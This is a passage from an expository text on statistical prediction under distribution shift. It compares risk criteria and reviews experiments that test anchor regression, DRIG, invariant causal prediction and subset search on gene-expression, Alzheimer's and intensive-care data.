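| Worst case | The largest variance | There is no upper limit |

A few extreme hospitals can determine the average, although it seems to require the least of the three criteria. In the example with three kinds of hospital, 92% of the mean variance comes from the 10% with bad machines. A random sample of ten hospitals has a 35% chance of including none of them. From such a sample, an analyst might estimate a mean variance of about 0.9 and give X2 a weight of 0.35, which leads to a risk of 12.3 in the hospitals that the sample missed. The same sample would also mislead someone who estimated the worst case from the data. That person could instead use knowledge of how laboratory machines fail to set a limit on the variance, but such knowledge rarely includes how often they fail, which the average depends on.

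The average is a natural choice when one organisation bears the consequences of all the errors and will use the predictor in many places, so that gains in some offset losses in others. It is harder to defend when the losses fall on particular people, such as the patients in the 10% of hospitals with bad machines, who get no benefit from better predictions elsewhere.

A quantile makes sense if somebody will notice when the predictor fails and stop using it. The risk of 6.75 then lasts only until someone checks the machine. Without monitoring, the criterion places no limit on the harm in the remaining 10%. To make the probability meaningful, Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 hospitals in the United States at random, training on their data, and then using the predictor in all the country's hospitals. They acknowledge that real environments are rarely independent draws. If several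 hospitals have the same supplier, for example, one faulty batch of machines can affect them all.

Both the average and the quantile also assume that the frequencies stay the same after the predictor comes into use. This is doubtful when people respond to the predictor, like the drivers who choose a car colour to get a lower insurance quote. Tampering may be rare today only because there is nothing to gain from it yet. In the example, the predictor with the best average risk does worse on average than X1 alone once the share of bad hospitals passes 23%. For the quantile predictor, the threshold is just over 5%. When the frequencies depend on the predictor, past data can't supply them. Of these criteria, only the worst case and regret can be used without them.

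## Do experiments on real data show the predicted pattern?

Experiments can compare predictors only in the recorded environments, not under every possible intervention. The theory still makes fairly specific predictions about these comparisons.

### What should we expect to see?

One version of the running example has two readings of severity, one from the laboratory machine (X2) and one from the bedside device (X3). Suppose the laboratory machine reads one unit too high in half the training hospitals and one unit too low in the other half, while the bedside devices are accurate everywhere. Least squares on the pooled data then gives the laboratory reading a weight of 0.2, and exposure and the bedside reading 0.4 each. Anchor regression with γ = 50 gives the laboratory reading only 0.01 and splits the rest equally between exposure and the bedside reading.

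| Test hospital | Risk using X1 alone | Risk of least squares | Risk of anchor regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both devices accurate | 1 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Laboratory machine off by 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Laboratory machine off by 3 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Bedside device off by 3 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.70 |

Least squares on all the covariates should therefore predict best when shifts are small, and a robust method should predict best when shifts are larger but in a direction that also varied in training. Neither is protected against shifts in a new direction. Anchor regression does worse than least squares in the last row because it puts less weight on the laboratory reading and more on the bedside one. The parent predictor is safe in every row, but only an analyst who knows the parents can use it.

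A good test of these predictions needs environments where we know what changed and have reason to think the outcome's own mechanism stayed the same. To test the parent predictor, we also need to know the outcome's causal parents. Experiments on genes come closest to meeting these requirements.

### Silencing genes one at a time

Kostin and colleagues use measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single human cells, some of which had one known gene silenced by CRISPR interference. They choose 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predict each one's activity from the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

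The training data for each problem consist of 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which the experimenters had silenced one of the three genes used as covariates. The test data consist of other cells with one covariate silenced. In 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of these cells, the silenced covariate differs from the one silenced in training, which represents a shift in a new direction. Each problem is repeated with each covariate as the one silenced in training, so every reported error is an average over 84 training sets.

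They compare least squares, anchor regression, DRIG (which also uses differences in variance between environments), invariant causal prediction, and their own estimator, which allows for shifts in new directions. They plot the errors without listing the values, but they describe the ranking. Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test data contained no new directions. Once a third of the test cells came from new directions, both did worse than least squares, and they fell further behind the new estimator as that share rose. Stronger shifts also raised the errors of the older invariance-based methods considerably, while the new estimator's error stayed fairly stable.

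The last two rows of the table above show this pattern, including the reversal between anchor regression and least squares. The comparison somewhat favours the new estimator, because Kostin and colleagues set it to allow for shifts in every direction, and anchor regression and DRIG can't be set this way.

One strength of the design is that the experimenters knew which gene they had silenced, and it was never the gene to be predicted. The outcome's mechanism was therefore unlikely to change unless the treatment had side effects. But the target's causal parents were unknown, and correlation alone can't identify them, since a gene that correlates with the target may regulate it, respond to it, or share a regulator with it. Invariant causal prediction can rarely find all the parents when only one covariate is silenced, so its results are weak evidence of how well the true parents would have predicted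 the target.

Two details make the results harder to compare with the theory. To vary the strength of the shift, Kostin and colleagues keep only the test cells in which the silenced gene's activity is closest to normal, for example the closest 10%. This isn't the same as a weaker intervention, because cells that stay near normal after treatment may be unusual in other ways. Their choice of γ = 50 also protects against smaller shifts than it might seem to, because only 20 of the 10,711 training cells had a silenced gene. If every cell counts equally, the anchor regression theorem covers shifts of only up to about 30% of the distance between silenced and untreated cells, though the method also did well on larger shifts.

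### Deleted genes and hidden genes

The developers of subset search had earlier run a more extreme test on yeast. Their data contain the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 unmodified samples and in 1,479 samples that each lack one known gene. For every target gene, they used a standard variable-selection method to pick ten predictors. The unmodified samples formed one training environment and the pooled deletion samples the other. They then tested on a single held-out sample that lacked one of the ten predictor genes.

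The experiments covered 39 problems in which the deleted gene was a cause of the target and 269 in which it was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause.

As expected, pooled least squares did well in the first group and badly in the second, where deleting the gene should leave the target unchanged. Always predicting the target's average did comparatively well in the second group but not in the first. Subset search gave reasonable predictions in both groups. They were about as good as those from a regression that used all ten genes in the first group and left out the deleted gene in the second. Subset search also made fewer severe mistakes than pooled least squares in the second group.

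I know of no clearer illustration of why the distinction between causes and correlates matters for prediction.

The experiment doesn't show how often the distinction matters, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for the second group and each test consists of one sample. The training data may also violate the theory's assumptions. Many of the pooled deletions were of genes outside the ten predictors, and if such a gene affects the target, deleting it changes the target's distribution given those ten.

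The developers of DRIG studied this problem in another set of human cells, predicting one of the ten most active genes from the other nine. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes silenced. In each of the hundreds of test environments, a gene outside the ten was silenced. The developers focused on the 50 test environments in which least squares, fitted to untreated cells, did worst.

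As γ increased, DRIG's largest error over these 50 environments fell, then levelled off once γ passed about 5. Anchor regression followed the same pattern with a larger worst-case error, which suggests that silencing genes changed the variances as well as the averages. Group optimisation, which minimises the largest training risk, did worse than both. Least squares was bound to do badly because the environments were chosen where it fails, so the results are better evidence of how the robust methods rank than of whether to use one.

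Results for single environments were more varied. In some, the error fell steadily as γ rose. In others it fell and then rose, or rose throughout. The researchers attribute these patterns to strong, moderate and weak shifts respectively, which matches the theory. But they inferred the strength of each shift from the errors themselves, so the match doesn't independently confirm the theory.

In this experiment, the target gene's mechanism could well have changed. A silenced gene outside the ten may act directly on the target, and the target itself was silenced in one of the training environments. DRIG can allow for such changes, but the theorem that predicting from the parents is optimal does not. The researchers also had to guess the causal structure. They chose their target because the variances suggested that it had little effect on the other nine genes.

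### Alzheimer's scores across age groups

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to use environments that already exist. Liu and colleagues predict how well people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease manage everyday activities, measured by a questionnaire. Their covariates are the volumes of 22 brain regions from scans and demographic and genetic information. They divide 757 cases into seven age groups, train on four groups chosen at random, test on the other three, and repeat this three times.

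The next table shows the largest mean squared error across the test groups and how much the error varied between them. The do-predictors treat the changeable variables as if someone had set them from outside.

| Method | Largest error | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| All covariates | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Optimisation over a ball around the training data | 1.18 | 0.15 |
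| Invariant causal prediction | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Subset search | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| Anchor regression | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| Do-predictor with the lowest held-out error | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Do-predictor with the lowest estimated worst-case risk | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Two variants of invariant risk minimisation had largest errors of 1.22 and 1.27. All the robust methods did better than ordinary prediction from every covariate. Invariant causal prediction reduced the largest error by 16%, and Liu and colleagues' method by 36%.

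The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because both methods choose from the same set of predictors. Selecting by held-out error gave a predictor with eight covariates, and selecting by estimated worst-case risk gave one with six. Across all the candidates, predictors with a lower estimated worst-case risk tended to have a lower actual largest error, while those with a lower held-out error tended to have a higher one. This supports the earlier point that accuracy on training environments is a poor guide to safety. The evidence is still thin, because there were only three random splits, the errors varied by about 0.1 between splits, and the smallest age group had 27 cases.

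Liu and colleagues used the data to infer both the causal graph and which variables change with age, without intervening on anything. In the inferred graph, the equations for the hippocampus, the caudate and the pallidum change between age groups. The graph also has arrows from the questionnaire score to parts of the brain. A questionnaire score can't cause the brain to shrink, so it must stand for the severity of the disease.

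A more serious worry is that the outcome's mechanism may change with age. Old age can make everyday activities harder for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's disease, so the same brain volumes could go with different scores at 60 and at 85. The theory behind the method assumes that the mechanism stays the same. The good results suggest that this wasn't a large problem in these data, but they can't rule it out.

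### Intensive care

Another experiment used DRIG to predict hospital patients' average heart rate two to three days after admission from 31 covariates. The training data covered 784 patients from four regions of the United States, and the test data covered 67 from a hospital in Boston. DRIG did better than pooled least squares, but anchor regression and group optimisation did not. This is weak evidence because the test set was small and came from a single hospital.

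*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* is a far larger study, with 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The researchers predict two blood measurements, lactate and creatinine, and two emergencies, circulatory failure and acute kidney injury. They test on each of six databases after training on the other five. They use the remaining three only for testing because they expected these to differ most from the rest. One covers children in China, one covers Chinese patients with suspected infections, and one, from hospitals around Chicago, records less data.

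They use linear anchor regression and a nonlinear version called anchor boosting, which builds its predictor from many small decision trees. With the database as the anchor, it works as follows:

1. Start by predicting the average outcome for everyone.
2. For each patient, take the current error and add γ − 1 times the average error in that patient's database.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts these numbers from the covariates.
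4. Set the value in each leaf of the tree to minimise the anchor regression objective.
5. Add a tenth of the tree's output to the predictions, and repeat from step 2 until there are 1,000 trees.

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary boosting, and a larger γ puts more weight on removing errors that all patients in a database share. For yes-or-no outcomes, the method uses a log loss instead of squared error. It lacks the linear method's worst-case guarantee, so the researchers rely on the intuition that similar errors across hospitals suggest robustness.

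The gains depended on the target hospital. These are the approximate reductions in mean squared error for predicting creatinine a day ahead, compared with γ = 1:

| Target database | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| Children, China | 3% | 1–3% |
| Suspected infections, China | None reported | 1–3% |
| Chicago | 1% | None reported |
| Salzburg | None reported | 1–3% |
| 207 hospitals across the United States | 1% | Slight |
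| Boston, 2001–2008 | 1% | Slight |
| Switzerland | 1% | None reported |

For acute kidney injury, anchor boosting improved a standard measure of accuracy for rare events by about 4% on the children's database and about 1% on some of the others.

These percentages look small, so the researchers also report how many patients from the target hospital a model trained only on local data would need to match the one trained elsewhere. Anchor boosting roughly doubled that number for the older Boston data, as did linear anchor regression for the American hospitals, Salzburg and the infection database. The children's database had the largest percentage gain but only a small gain by this measure, since fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the models.

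The researchers conclude that the methods help most where the target differs most from the training data. This fits the theory, but the pattern depends partly on how gains are measured. The most unusual hospital has the clearest percentage gain, but some of the largest gains in number of patients are for American hospitals that the researchers had not expected to be unusual.

An analyst might also fail to obtain these gains, because they require a good γ. Choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. Knowing the likely size of the shift wouldn't be enough to choose γ either. When the researchers made the ordinary penalty on the size of the coefficients ten times stronger, the best γ for the linear method fell about tenfold, which the theorem doesn't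 explain.

Anchor regression also helped in cases where its assumptions are violated. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient and shouldn't serve as an anchor. Using them as an anchor still reduced the error for some targets, and so did using the patient's identity. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust to such violations. Some of the benefit may come from general regularisation and have little to do with causal structure.

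We know less about what changed in this experiment than in any of the others. The hospitals differ in equipment, treatment policies, types of patient and which measurements they record. The definition of the outcome also differs, at least for the two emergencies, because some databases rarely record blood pressure or urine output and the researchers had to define the absence of an emergency differently there. The study tests whether penalising differences between hospitals improves predictions. Nobody tried to identify the parents among the 100 to 200 covariates, and the study doesn't include a parent predictor, so it doesn't test whether predicting from the parents is worst-case optimal.

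The study also shows how many local patients are needed to match the predictions made from all the outside data. For five of the six similar databases, it took about 1,500 to 15,000. For the children's database, it took about 100 when predicting either blood measurement.

### Why do all-feature predictors win on benchmarks?

Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that on tabular datasets, predictors using all the available features were more accurate than predictors using only causes, even in new environments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the largest risk over a set that includes interventions strong enough to make the other features useless or misleading. A benchmark contains only a few recorded environments, which may include no such intervention. In the table at the start of this section, least squares is more accurate than the parent predictor until the laboratory machine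 is off by four units, four times as much as in training. The theorem also doesn't apply if the outcome's mechanism changes or the list of causes is incomplete, and both are likely in data on people.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether all-feature predictors do well simply because most features in these datasets are causes of the outcome. They simulated data with 50 covariates and varied the proportion of causes to effects. Although no method was best everywhere, ordinary methods held up well even when the covariates included effects, so the direction of causation does not fully explain why all-feature predictors do well.

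Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes also let researchers check whether invariance helps find causes in real data. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) does this for six datasets, using a learner that builds simple rules and tests them for invariance. With models of size ten, this learner picked more of the known causes on four datasets than the same kind of learner without the tests, and tied with it on a fifth. It also beat random selection on four of the six datasets, while the learner without the tests did so on two. Invariance therefore carries some information about causes in these data, but not enough to recover the parents reliably.
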